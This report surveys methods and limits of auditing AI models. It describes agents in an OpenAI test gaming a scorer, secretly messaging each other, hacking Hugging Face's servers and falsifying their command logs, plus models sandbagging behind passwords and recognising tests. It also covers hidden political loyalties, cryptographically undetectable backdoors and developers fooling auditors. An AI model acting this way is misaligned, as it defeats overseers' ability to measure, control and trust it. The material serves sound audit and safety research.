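The logit lens is a white-box tool that turns a model's intermediate activations into the tokens they would produce if the model stopped there. It improved most on the models whose general ability had recovered most. In another collection of 19 models, its success correlated at 0.76 with the models' scores on a general knowledge test. A white-box tool can therefore look worse on a damaged test model than it would on an undamaged commercial one.

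The bias can also favour white-box tools, because narrow training sometimes leaves such an obvious trace in the activations that a simple tool can identify what the training was about. Neither AuditBench nor the game by Marks and colleagues can show how much access to internals would help with a behaviour that arose by accident during ordinary training.

### A loyalty that queries missed

Several AuditBench behaviours appear in many ordinary conversations. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested a much narrower behaviour. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit a particular politician, but only when users expressed extreme views that leaned toward such acts. Otherwise, the models behaved like normal assistants.

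In the right kind of conversation, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. The rate was at most 2.5% in similar conversations without the extreme views, and at most 1% in similar conversations about a different politician. An auditor therefore had to find both the situation and the person, because finding only one rarely revealed the loyalty.

Lamerton and Roger tried five black-box techniques, including direct questions, fixed beginnings and messages written by the model, with ten prompts per technique and three answers per prompt. Auditors who did not know which politician was involved found nothing in 3,150 answers from seven trained models, even when they knew what kind of conversation would trigger the loyalty. When they knew the politician, the best technique succeeded in 17% of answers on one model, and most still found nothing.

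Petri, which holds longer conversations and adapts to the answers, also failed without the politician's name. When given both the name and the trigger, it produced the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models. But it also got similar-looking answers in 70% of conversations with an untrained model, so these successes were hard to interpret.

Access to the training data helped more than queries did. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning random training conversations were, and it picked out planted examples even when they were a small share of the data, though less precisely as the share fell. This fits the game by Marks and colleagues, where the winning teams also had the training data. Lamerton and Roger did not test tools that read activations, so it is unknown whether access to the weights alone would have revealed the loyalty.

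### Backdoors that no practical number of queries can find

A more persistent auditor might have found the politician by trying many names. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a developer can hide a behaviour so well that trying more inputs doesn't reveal it. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company secretly builds in a backdoor, a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, and sells its use to applicants. The bank tests the classifier and finds nothing wrong.

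A simple version of the backdoor uses a checksum. The company divides the numbers in the input into n groups and picks a secret bit, 0 or 1, for each group. The backdoor opens only if the count of non-negative numbers in every group is odd where the secret bit is 1 and even where it is 0. Each group matches by chance half the time, so an input opens the backdoor by accident with probability

2⁻ⁿ

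The chance is about one in a million with 20 groups, and with 100 groups it is so small that no auditor could expect to see it happen. But someone who knows the secret bits can open the backdoor by flipping the sign of at most one number per group.

With the checksum, anyone who can read the model can find the secret bits and use the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace it with a digital signature, which software companies use to prove that an update comes from them. A signature scheme has two keys. The owner of the secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot produce one.

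The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message m and the rest as a possible signature s. It runs the check alongside the original model h:

output = the answer the attacker wants, if s is a valid signature of m

output = h(m, s), otherwise

To use the backdoor, the attacker signs m and writes the signature into the part of the input where small changes go unnoticed, such as the last digits of many numbers. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the two models give the same answers in every test of accuracy.

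The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an auditor could efficiently find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. That input would have to contain a valid signature, so the auditor would have forged one without the secret key. An auditor therefore can't find the backdoor efficiently through queries unless signatures can be forged efficiently. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption.

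Log-probabilities would not help the auditor, because the two models also give the same scores for every input the auditor can find. The result is consistent with the bound from zero failures, because inputs with valid signatures are a vanishingly small share of any ordinary source.

An auditor with access to the weights may notice the signature check in this construction. But Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor for a simple type of network with one hidden layer, and proved that nobody can detect it efficiently even with the weights and the training data, assuming that certain lattice problems are hard. To plant it, the company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues have no such proof for the large networks in commercial use.

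The theorem applies to developers who hide something on purpose, not to accidental flaws, which have no secret key protecting them. It rules out any general claim that an audit through an API has shown a model to be free of backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest neutralising a backdoor without finding it, for example by adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the changes the attacker makes, and more noise makes the answers less accurate.

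### Developers who recognise the auditor

A developer can deceive an auditor without cryptography by giving the auditor different answers from everyone else. A blog post on *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) compares this to Dieselgate, in which car software detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent case reported by Reuters. Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to find scam advertisements in its public ad library, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found.

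Very few false answers may be enough. Let d be the true difference between two groups' approval rates, ε the largest difference allowed and n_min the size of the smaller group in the audit. To pass, the developer has to change at least this many answers:

m ≥ (d − ε) × n_min

Suppose an auditor sends 400 applications, half from men and half from women. The rule allows a difference of 25 percentage points between the two groups, and the true difference is 26. One percentage point of a group of 200 is two applications, so the developer can hide the violation by changing two answers.

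The auditor can include some questions whose true answers are already known. If there are k of them among n questions, and the developer fails to recognise each one with probability q, the chance of catching at least one changed answer is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

If the developer changes two of 400 answers and q = 0.8, an auditor who knows five of the answers catches the developer 2% of the time, and one who knows 50 does so 18% of the time.

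The known answers must also stay secret. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) proved this in a general form in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*. They describe an auditor's prior knowledge as the set of models that an honest developer might plausibly have. A developer who knows this set can answer the audit with a model from it that also satisfies the fairness rule, so the answers look both fair and honest. Public benchmarks therefore offer no protection, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that auditors collect their own labelled data and keep it private.

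Godinot and colleagues instead hide from the developer which questions the audit uses. The developer first answers a large set of questions, perhaps 2,000, and commits to the answers with a cryptographic fingerprint. The auditor then retrieves 400 of the answers by private information retrieval, which lets someone read database entries without the owner learning which ones. Retrieving one entry from a one-gigabyte database took only about a tenth of a second.

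The developer in the example now has to make the answers look fair in a sample it cannot see. Godinot and colleagues prove a bound by which changing 220 of the 2,000 answers would guarantee at least a 95% chance of passing. With five known answers, the auditor would then catch the developer about 37% of the time, compared with 2% before.

A developer willing to take more risk could change far fewer answers. Ten changes would bring the difference across all 2,000 answers down to exactly 25 points, and the hidden sample would then pass about half the time. That is the same share as two changes in 400, so known answers would be no more likely to expose the developer. The protocol therefore forces the developer to choose between a high risk of failing and a higher risk of exposure. In experiments on credit, criminal-risk and hate-speech data, it often roughly doubled the chance of detection.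 On the hate-speech data, where the smaller group made up only 8% of the examples, the chance stayed very low even with 50 known answers.

Only a regulator or a willing developer can set up such a protocol, but ordinary API access can support it. Godinot and colleagues point out that an auditor can get known answers by querying the public service. An unannounced outsider with a customer account can therefore help check an official audit that has much deeper access.

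A developer can also answer honestly during the audit and change the model afterwards. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) assume that the changed model must repeat its old answers to the auditor's questions, since the auditor could ask them again. They prove that if the model is flexible enough to fit any set of answers, no method of choosing questions protects the auditor better than random sampling, because each answer constrains the model on only one input.

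This limits methods such as BAFA, which choose each question based on earlier answers. They need fewer questions to measure the model as it is today, but they give no extra protection against a developer who replaces a large, flexible model after the audit.

### Models that recognise the test

A model may also notice a test without help from its developer. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) found that large language models often know when they are being evaluated. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues cited this awareness as one reason auditors need ways to detect manipulated evidence. Hiding which questions count does not solve this problem, because a model that recognises test questions could treat all 2,000 of them as a test.

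The main worry is sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that underperformed on them could be released with too few. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a game at the UK AI Security Institute to see whether auditors would notice it. One team prepared five models, two of which did worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the team gave them odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

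The auditing team first had 160 person-hours, in which it could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but not train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly, whereas coin flips would have got 2.5 right on average. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging.

Black-box methods failed because the opposing team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model. The sandbagging models' wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes, and the behavior of the models that were not sandbagging looked more suspicious. Detectors that read activations did better and flagged one sandbagging model on many tests, but the double negatives also caused false alarms. The black-box methods had mostly worked in an earlier practice game with simpler models. An audit method's success on easy cases is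 therefore poor evidence that it will work against a capable opponent.

The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test brought both sandbagging models up to their full ability on that test. Some models that weren't sandbagging improved too, which made the sandbagging ones hard to identify, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. But for an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, measuring its true ability matters more than determining whether it was sandbagging.

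Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform of their own accord. They had only one auditing team and ten models across both games, too few to estimate how often any method works. Training the models on examples from tests where they had not hidden their ability failed to restore the hidden ability on the other tests.

An auditor without the weights could try this through a developer's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI is closing its own, so an auditor would need the company's agreement to try this on its models.

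## Research interfaces that run an auditor's code on a model

In the strict sense, de facto white-box access requires an interface that lets auditors send code to the developer's servers and get back only the results.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service based at Northeastern University with money from the US National Science Foundation, runs users' code on the models it hosts. It hosts only models with public weights, so it shows how such an interface can work but not whether the developers of closed models will offer one.

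### Replacing one activation on a remote model

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe the service together with nnsight, the software library in which its users write their experiments. One of their examples tests where Llama 3.1 8B keeps its knowledge of a landmark's location. The model has to continue two sentences, "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". The experiment copies the activations for the Colosseum into the sentence about the Louvre, a technique known as activation patching. The published code runs on the user's own computer, and one extra setting sends it to NDIF instead. The remote version then works as follows:

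1. The auditor writes about a dozen lines of Python. The auditor's computer holds only an outline of the model, with the names and sizes of its layers but no weights. Instead of running the lines that touch the model, nnsight records them as a graph, which lists each operation and the points where it reads from the model or writes to it.
2. When the recording ends, nnsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF. The server puts it in a queue for the machines that hold the model.
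3. The model processes both sentences. After the sixth layer, the server overwrites the activations at the end of "Louvre" with those from the end of "Colosseum", and the remaining layers continue from the altered values.
4. The server sends back the values that the auditor marked for saving, which here are the logits, and clears the others from memory.

With the copied activations, the model's answer for the Louvre changes from "Paris" to "Rome". This is stronger evidence than being able to read "Rome" from the activations with a classifier, because it shows that the model uses the information at that point. An auditor could similarly test a hiring model by swapping only the activations for an applicant's name and checking whether the recommendation changes. Through an ordinary API, the auditor could change the name itself and learn whether it affects the recommendation, but not where in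 the model the effect occurs.

The same mechanism can calculate gradients, train a probe on hidden states or fine-tune a small set of added weights, all on the server. It therefore supports most of the techniques that Casper and colleagues list as requiring de facto white-box access.

### Shared models and measured delays

NDIF runs on the Delta computing cluster at the University of Illinois. It is free for researchers and teachers who have a US affiliation or a collaborator with one, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. NDIF's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, lists models ranging from GPT-J, which has six billion weights, to Llama 3.1 405B, and includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator. Users can also ask the service to load other open models.

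The service keeps one copy of a model in memory and runs queued experiments on it in turn. Each experiment's changes apply only to its own run, so the next user gets the original model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with Garçon, a tool Anthropic built for its own researchers. Garçon accepts arbitrary code, which makes it unsafe for users to share a copy of the model, so each user needs a separate one. At least one developer of closed models has therefore already built remote access to model internals, though only for its staff.

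Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 examples, once on a machine they controlled with four H100 GPUs and once through NDIF. All times are in seconds.

| Model | Own machine: loading | Own machine: experiment | NDIF: set-up | NDIF: experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 125M | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 |

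The remote experiments are slower, but NDIF saves the time needed to load the weights. An auditor with their own machine loads them only once, so running locally becomes faster overall after about eight experiments on the 8B model or 114 on the 70B model. The service's main benefit is therefore that the auditor doesn't need the hardware. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a model with 530 billion weights, which needs a terabyte of GPU memory just to run.

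Delays of this size matter little for most audits. A gradient-guided search of 500 steps on the 8B model, with one request per step, would take about five and a half minutes longer than on the auditor's own machine. By comparison, the search that used Gemini's training losses, without gradients, took 16 hours per example. The auditor can also bundle many runs into one request, which avoids most of the delay.

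Queues are a bigger problem. In a load test with up to 100 simulated users on a single GPU, the median response time rose roughly in proportion to the number of users and became less predictable. A developer that offered such an interface would have to reserve enough hardware for auditors or accept that auditors would wait longest when many were testing the same new model.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think it is technically feasible for companies to offer this kind of access to closed models, and encourage them to do so. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents such access as a middle way between closed models, which concentrate power in a few companies, and open models, whose harms nobody is accountable for. But NDIF has never had to keep weights secret, because anyone can download the weights of the models it hosts. Even the outline of the model that nnsight puts on the user's computer would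 be a problem for some developers, because it includes layer widths, which OpenAI asked researchers not to publish for its models.

### Reconstructing weights from activations and gradients

Keeping the weights on the server does not by itself protect them. Many of the steps inside a model multiply a list of activations x by a matrix of weights W to produce a new list y:

y = W x

Suppose the rows of W are (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the interface shows the auditor both x and y. For x = (1, 0), the auditor sees y = (2, 0), which is the first column of W. For x = (1, 1), the auditor sees y = (3, 3). Subtracting the first result from the second gives (1, 3), which is the second column, so the auditor now has every weight in the layer.

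A gradient can reveal even more at once. The gradient of the first number in y with respect to x is

∂y₁/∂x = (2, 1)

This is the first row of W, so two gradients are enough for the whole matrix.

The same calculation works on a layer of realistic size. If x has 4,096 numbers, the auditor needs 4,096 linearly independent examples of x, each with its y, or somewhat more to average out rounding errors. Each token in a text supplies one example, so a document of a few thousand words could be enough. An auditor querying an ordinary API can recover at most the last layer, and only up to an unknown change of coordinates. An interface that returns the activations on both sides of every matrix would let the auditor recover all the matrices without that ambiguity.

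Casper and colleagues conclude that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for security. A small subset of the weights is unlikely to help anyone rebuild the model, and other results can contain the same information as the weights. For example, if an interface returns the product of a weight and an activation as 6, and the auditor knows the activation is 3, the weight must be 2.

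### Limits on what leaves the server

One safeguard is to limit how much data the auditor can take away. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes. If the auditor's results can't exceed 100 megabytes in total, they can't contain more than about 0.07% of that, whatever the auditor requests. The limit doesn't protect small secrets such as the width of a layer, which is a single number.

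How much an output limit restricts an auditor depends on the analysis. In Llama 3.1 70B, the activations after each of the 80 layers for a 1,000-token transcript take up about 1.3 gigabytes, 13 times the limit in this example. But a probe that runs on the server and returns one score per transcript could process a million transcripts and send back only 2 megabytes. The limit therefore barely affects auditors who know what they want to measure, and mainly hurts those who want to look through the activations for something unexpected, because they need another program for each new idea.

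Returning less data can also make an audit faster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with Petals, a system that sends activations to the user's computer for editing and then back to the server. NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it did the editing and the measurement on the server and returned only the final numbers.

Developers can also log what auditors do. Charnock and colleagues recommend recording who connected to a server, which files they opened and which operations they ran. Logging hardly slows an audit, and a developer can use the records to spot a series of requests that look harmless individually but together would reveal a layer. But the same records would show a deceptive developer which tests to prepare for.

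Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer should be able to object to requests it considers too risky and have the dispute adjudicated. They don't specify who would decide or how quickly. If each ruling took two working days and the auditor needed each result before choosing the next test, the auditor could complete at most five rounds of disputed tests in two weeks. A developer could also object just to use up the auditor's time, so the process would need deadlines and perhaps a rule that lets undisputed tests continue in the meantime.

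### Tests written on a mock model

Casper and colleagues also discuss a proposal for a flexible query interface. The developer gives the auditor complete access to a mock model and mock data, which have the same format as the real ones but invented contents. The auditor writes and debugs tests on these, then submits the finished code to run on the real model.

The developer can review the code before it runs, and the auditor doesn't have to use up reviews on programming errors. But the auditor can't learn anything from the mock model about how the real one behaves. An auditor who wants to train a lie detector, for example, can't use the mock model to find out which layer works best. The submitted program has to test every layer and report the scores, or the auditor needs another review after each attempt. This design therefore suits planned experiments better than open-ended searches for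 a hidden objective.

### Enclaves that hide the model and the test

Auditors also have secrets to protect. If a developer sees the test questions, the questions may end up in the training data, deliberately or by accident, and later scores will be too high. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements for outside evaluation protect the evaluators' secrets especially poorly. An ordinary API sends every question to the developer in readable form, and a code review that covers the questions would also reveal them.

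A secure enclave can protect both the developer's model and the auditor's questions. This processor encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so even the computer's owner can't read the data. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the auditor each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed on before sending in the model and the questions. Both have to trust that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer won't work together against them, and that nobody will find a flaw in the hardware, as researchers have in earlier enclaves.

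OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. Neither side risked anything secret, because GPT-2, a small open model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset for the institute's questions. A researcher wrote the test using mock versions of the model and the dataset. Staff at the two organisations then reviewed and signed the code, and the enclave ran it, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

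Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. The enclave took 1 minute and 11 seconds to receive the files, do the computation and deliver the result. People spent the rest of the time writing, checking and approving. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues still listed as a drawback of enclaves that all parties must be online at once. At 28 minutes per test, a team that did nothing else could complete about 17 tests in an eight-hour day. That is enough for large batches of fixed questions, but too slow for a search in which every step needs new code.

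The pilot also left the model's architecture visible to the researcher, which a developer of closed models would probably not accept. Participants complained that they had to check too much technical detail and asked for something as simple as the lock icon in a web browser.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* judged that enclaves would need to become significantly more efficient before auditors could use them on leading models. In August, Google DeepMind announced that outsiders had used an enclave to test the proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents this approach as a way to keep test questions out of a model's training without the developer handing over the weights.

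AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with questions from the industry consortium MLCommons on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed these questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

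If both sides have to read all the code before it runs, Google has to show the auditor how its model works, a problem that the 2024 pilot avoided. OpenMined's software therefore lets each side hide parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list. These functions do arithmetic inside the enclave and can't send data out of it. The auditor can then be confident that the hidden code doesn't leak the questions, even without knowing what it computes.

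This did not fully work for Gemini. Trask and colleagues report that the model relied on Google's own functions, which would have taken too much engineering to replace. AVERI therefore went ahead knowing that it could neither inspect all the code nor rely on the approved list. Google's services also signed and verified the enclave's fingerprint, and outsiders can't rebuild every part of the operating system to check it. So AVERI had to trust Google, the company under test, more than the design intends.

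Trask and colleagues give no scores or running times for the Gemini tests. They cite a computing overhead of less than 5% for enclaves and describe legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. Doubts about efficiency remain because Flash Lite ran on a single GPU, while the largest models need many, and Trask and colleagues leave enclaves that span many machines to future work. In such enclaves, the timing of messages between GPUs could also leak information about the model, according to the 2024 report.

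Both pilots tested only the model's answers, so the auditors learned nothing about Gemini that they couldn't have learned through an API with a trustworthy promise of secrecy. Because an enclave holds the weights, it could in principle also run code that reads activations or calculates gradients. The developer would still need to limit the results, since an enclave doesn't stop an approved result from containing information about the weights.

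NIST, the US standards institute, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and plans to use the results to develop voluntary standards.

### Auditors on the developer's premises

Casper and colleagues see on-site access as an alternative to research interfaces. Auditors work in a secure room at the developer's offices, where they have unrestricted access to the model but cannot take it with them. They can follow up an unexpected result immediately, without writing a program for a mock model or waiting for a ruling. Other industries already pay for on-site inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities.

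Developers already trust their own employees with such access, under confidentiality agreements. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could sign similar ones, and that employees may be the greater risk because competitors regularly try to hire them. They are less sure that a company could enforce the agreements as effectively against auditors without outside legal rules. Charnock and colleagues list further precautions from other industries, such as background checks, escorts, temporary accounts and a ban on connecting outside devices to the wireless network. These all take the developer's staff time, which may be scarce just before a release.

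During an on-site visit, questions that an auditor types into the developer's computers are at least as exposed as those sent through an API, unless the two sides also use an enclave. An auditor might therefore use an enclave for private test questions and save the visit for work on the model's internals.

Among these projects, Google's pilot went furthest towards opening a closed model to outsiders, but it only tested the answers of one small model. Trask and colleagues write that some evaluators get direct access to weights for work such as probing activations, but that for the leading models these tend to be people with deep ties to the developer, such as its employees.

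## Time, rate limits and permission in outside evaluations

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately on hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Many had impossible exercises, so they looked for ways to trick the scoring software. They found a way to leave each other messages and eventually broke into Hugging Face's servers in search of clues about the scorer.

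METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers found when OpenAI let them investigate, and the terms they worked under. METR is a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models. Goyal and colleagues cite the investigation as an example of how little authority outside auditors have. They note that the researchers had six days and seven agreed questions, that they could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's report confirms these limits, but some mattered less than they seem to, and others mattered more.

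### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators were not allowed to query the main model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they cooperated, whether they hid their actions, and whether the benchmark itself had contributed. OpenAI added the last question. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

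The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. They could reconstruct the attack and the agents' stated motives, but could not rerun the main model to see whether it would have behaved differently if, for example, its exercises had been solvable. This is almost the reverse of the access an API customer has, who can put any question to a model but cannot see what it has done elsewhere.

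The length of the investigation affected its findings. It was planned to last two days, during which OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts. To check how complete these were, METR later picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and METR traced only three of those. OpenAI ran a larger check and traced about 25% of such messages.

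OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them a much fuller set of data on the last visit. They then identified a likely author for 99 of 100 random messages. They also found that some agents had falsified the record of their own commands, and at least 96 transcripts show this clearly. A report based only on the first two days would have missed the falsification.

Even six days would have been too short without unusually high rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given time. OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. If the average transcript had three million tokens, reading all 1,300 once to answer a single question would take over an hour and a half at the first limit and about ten minutes at the last. The input for each reading would cost $39,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price. The investigators used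 about $400,000 of free credits.

They had to leave most of this reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to accept the attackers' view of events. METR noticed no case where the agents lied in their analysis, but could not rule it out.

OpenAI also limited the published report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the rest, and states that the report notes anything else important that OpenAI removed. METR also wanted to be invited again. The investigators write that they knew a report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

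OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. METR did not see OpenAI's account before publication, so METR's investigation does not confirm that account.

### From one week to eleven

Six days is close to the time outside evaluators have had to test a new model before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. They write that evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses in one to three weeks, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. In a week, for instance, the search guided by Gemini's training losses would have covered fewer than three examples on the slower model.

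Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have recognised them as tests. If it did, it may have behaved well only because it knew it was being observed, and collecting more answers to the same tests would not rule this out.

Several evaluations in 2026 involved greater access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. In March, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after receiving the unredacted text and other material.

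Two further reviews, both of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, show how much a review depends on the material reviewers are given. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, for METR, working only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think Anthropic's evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but made no redactions.

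The other review drew on a much larger project. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. This took roughly 140 working days of staff time, compared with 18 at OpenAI, where three people worked for six days.

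With this data, METR could make its own estimate instead of only judging Anthropic's reasoning. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

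| Evaluation | What the evaluators had | What they could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, by Apollo | A week or less with the model before release | It rarely deceived in tests, perhaps because it recognised them |
| OpenAI incident, by METR and Redwood Research | Six days on site, transcripts and messages | What the agents did and the reasons they gave, but not how training produced the behaviour |
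| Anthropic's section on misalignment, by Jurkovic and colleagues | The internal report only | Risk probably low, but the evidence could not rule out misalignment |
| Anthropic's pace of research, by METR | Eleven weeks, interviews and internal data | Progress about twice as fast as before, with a wide margin of error |

Readers can check much less of the last result than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Deeper access gave METR a firmer basis for its judgement, but the public has to take more of that judgement on trust. By contrast, anyone with an account can repeat the queries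 in an API experiment while the model remains available.

### Failed requests that look like answers

Most evaluators have only API access, and they often struggle to use even that. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists the problems they face. Very large models time out. Some bugs appear only after a benchmark has been running for hours. Rate limits are "crushingly low". Providers add new settings without warning, or substitute a weaker or quantised model when their servers are overloaded. A model may also change during an evaluation, which makes the earlier results useless.

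A rate limit sets the minimum time an auditor needs to send a given number of queries. Bringing the bound for a large service down to one failure a day takes 30 million clean queries. Sending them would take almost three years at 20 requests a minute, or three weeks of uninterrupted testing at 1,000 a minute.

Faults can also corrupt the results without anyone noticing. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), AI agents managed companies in a simulated supply chain. In the first round, 22 of the 288 requests to a DeepSeek model failed, and so did 8 requests to a model called Luna. The simulation recorded each failure as an order for zero goods and a broken rule, so the models appeared to be making bad decisions. Luna's failures came from a limit of 20 requests a minute and stopped once the software stayed within it. In the second round, the DeepSeek model failed seven more times because it used all of its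 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning and never wrote an answer.

In *SPEAR* (2026), a study of automated prompt improvement, rate limits sometimes affected 5% to 30% of the questions in an evaluation, and retrying after 1.5 seconds did not help. The researchers had to resend the failed requests at one per second, with 30-second pauses between rounds. Their software could also count an answer removed by a content filter as an ordinary wrong answer.

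Failed requests can make a model look less capable or safer than it is, depending on the test. If 20% of requests fail at random and the software counts failures as wrong answers, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly will have a measured accuracy of only 64%. In a safety test, the software may count an empty answer as harmless. At the same failure rate, a model that gives harmful answers 10% of the time would then appear to do so only 8% of the time. *MANGO Arena* recommends separately reporting how often a model didn't answer.

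An auditor can correct for failed requests if the log identifies them, but correcting for a change in the model is harder. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compared answers collected a year apart in a fairness audit. The records from 2025 did not show which model had answered, so the comparison could establish that the model behind a name had changed but not why. The researchers also saw a change in Claude's results within five weeks. They could not tell whether it was real, because they had repeated the test only once and did not know how much the results normally varied. A few repeated runs at the start would have given them an estimate of that variation to compare the change with.

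### Permission to test

An auditor with an ordinary account also needs the developer's permission, which the terms of service may withhold. *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores companies on what they disclose after releasing a model, includes a criterion on those terms. A company fails it if its terms prohibit benchmarking, or contain restrictions that would reasonably prevent outsiders from testing its models or publishing the results. Researchers who probe models also risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats, according to Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*

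Some of these conflicts arise because safety tests look like misuse. Even at OpenAI's offices, METR's investigators triggered anti-hacking filters when they asked GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI gave them a version without those filters, which they describe as crucial to their work. An outsider with a customer account would probably have had to drop that part of the analysis or risk suspension.

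Developers have reasons to be cautious about outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who finds a way past a safety filter holds information that would help attackers, and that a malicious evaluator could use a model without refusals to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another, and supervising evaluators takes staff time. These are reasons to control special access and to give developers time to fix a weakness before anyone publishes it, but they are much weaker reasons to oppose publishing benchmark results for a model that anyone can already buy.

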